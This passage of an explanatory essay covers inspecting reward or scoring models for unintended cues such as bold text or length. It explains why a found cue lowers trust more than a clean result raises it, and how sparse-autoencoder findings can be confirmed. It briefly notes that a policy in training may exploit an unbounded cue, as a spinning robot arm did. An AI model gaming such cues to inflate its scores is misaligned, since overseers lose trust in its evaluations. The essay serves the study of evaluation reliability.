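In this example, passing triples the odds that the model is sound, while failing divides them by seven. These numbers depend on the error rates, but there are more general reasons to expect that finding a cue will lower trust more than a clean result raises it.

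One counterfactual pair can show that bold text raises an answer's score. But to show that no cue raises it, an inspector would have to rule out every cue at every strength and in every context, including cues that nobody has described.

A clean inspection result justifies trust in the verdict only if the rest of the argument also holds. If each of the five premises independently had a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only 59%. Finding that an unintended cue accounts for much of the score is enough to undermine the argument. The inspector doesn't need to show that the cue will mislead the model on the new option, because the reason for trusting the model was that its scores came from intended features. The option may still be good, but the model's high score is no longer much reason to think so.

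Some cues should lower trust only slightly. A cue that can add at most 0.1 points won't change the order of two proposals that are three points apart. But if a cue can grow without limit, a policy in training may find ways to increase it, as the spinning robot arm did. Giving some weight to length can even be justified. Other apparent cues come from the test itself, for example when a rewriter also tidies the text.

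An inspector can often resolve such doubts by confirming the cue with a different method, but this again helps more when a cue has been found than when none has. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None earns a clear yes on all three, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, though these ratings are the researchers' own assessments. If another autoencoder would have produced a different list of features, finding no cue on the first list is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on one. When an autoencoder does suggest a cue, the inspector can add it to a hundred answers and see whether the scores rise. If they do, the model responds to the cue, whether or not a second autoencoder would have found it.
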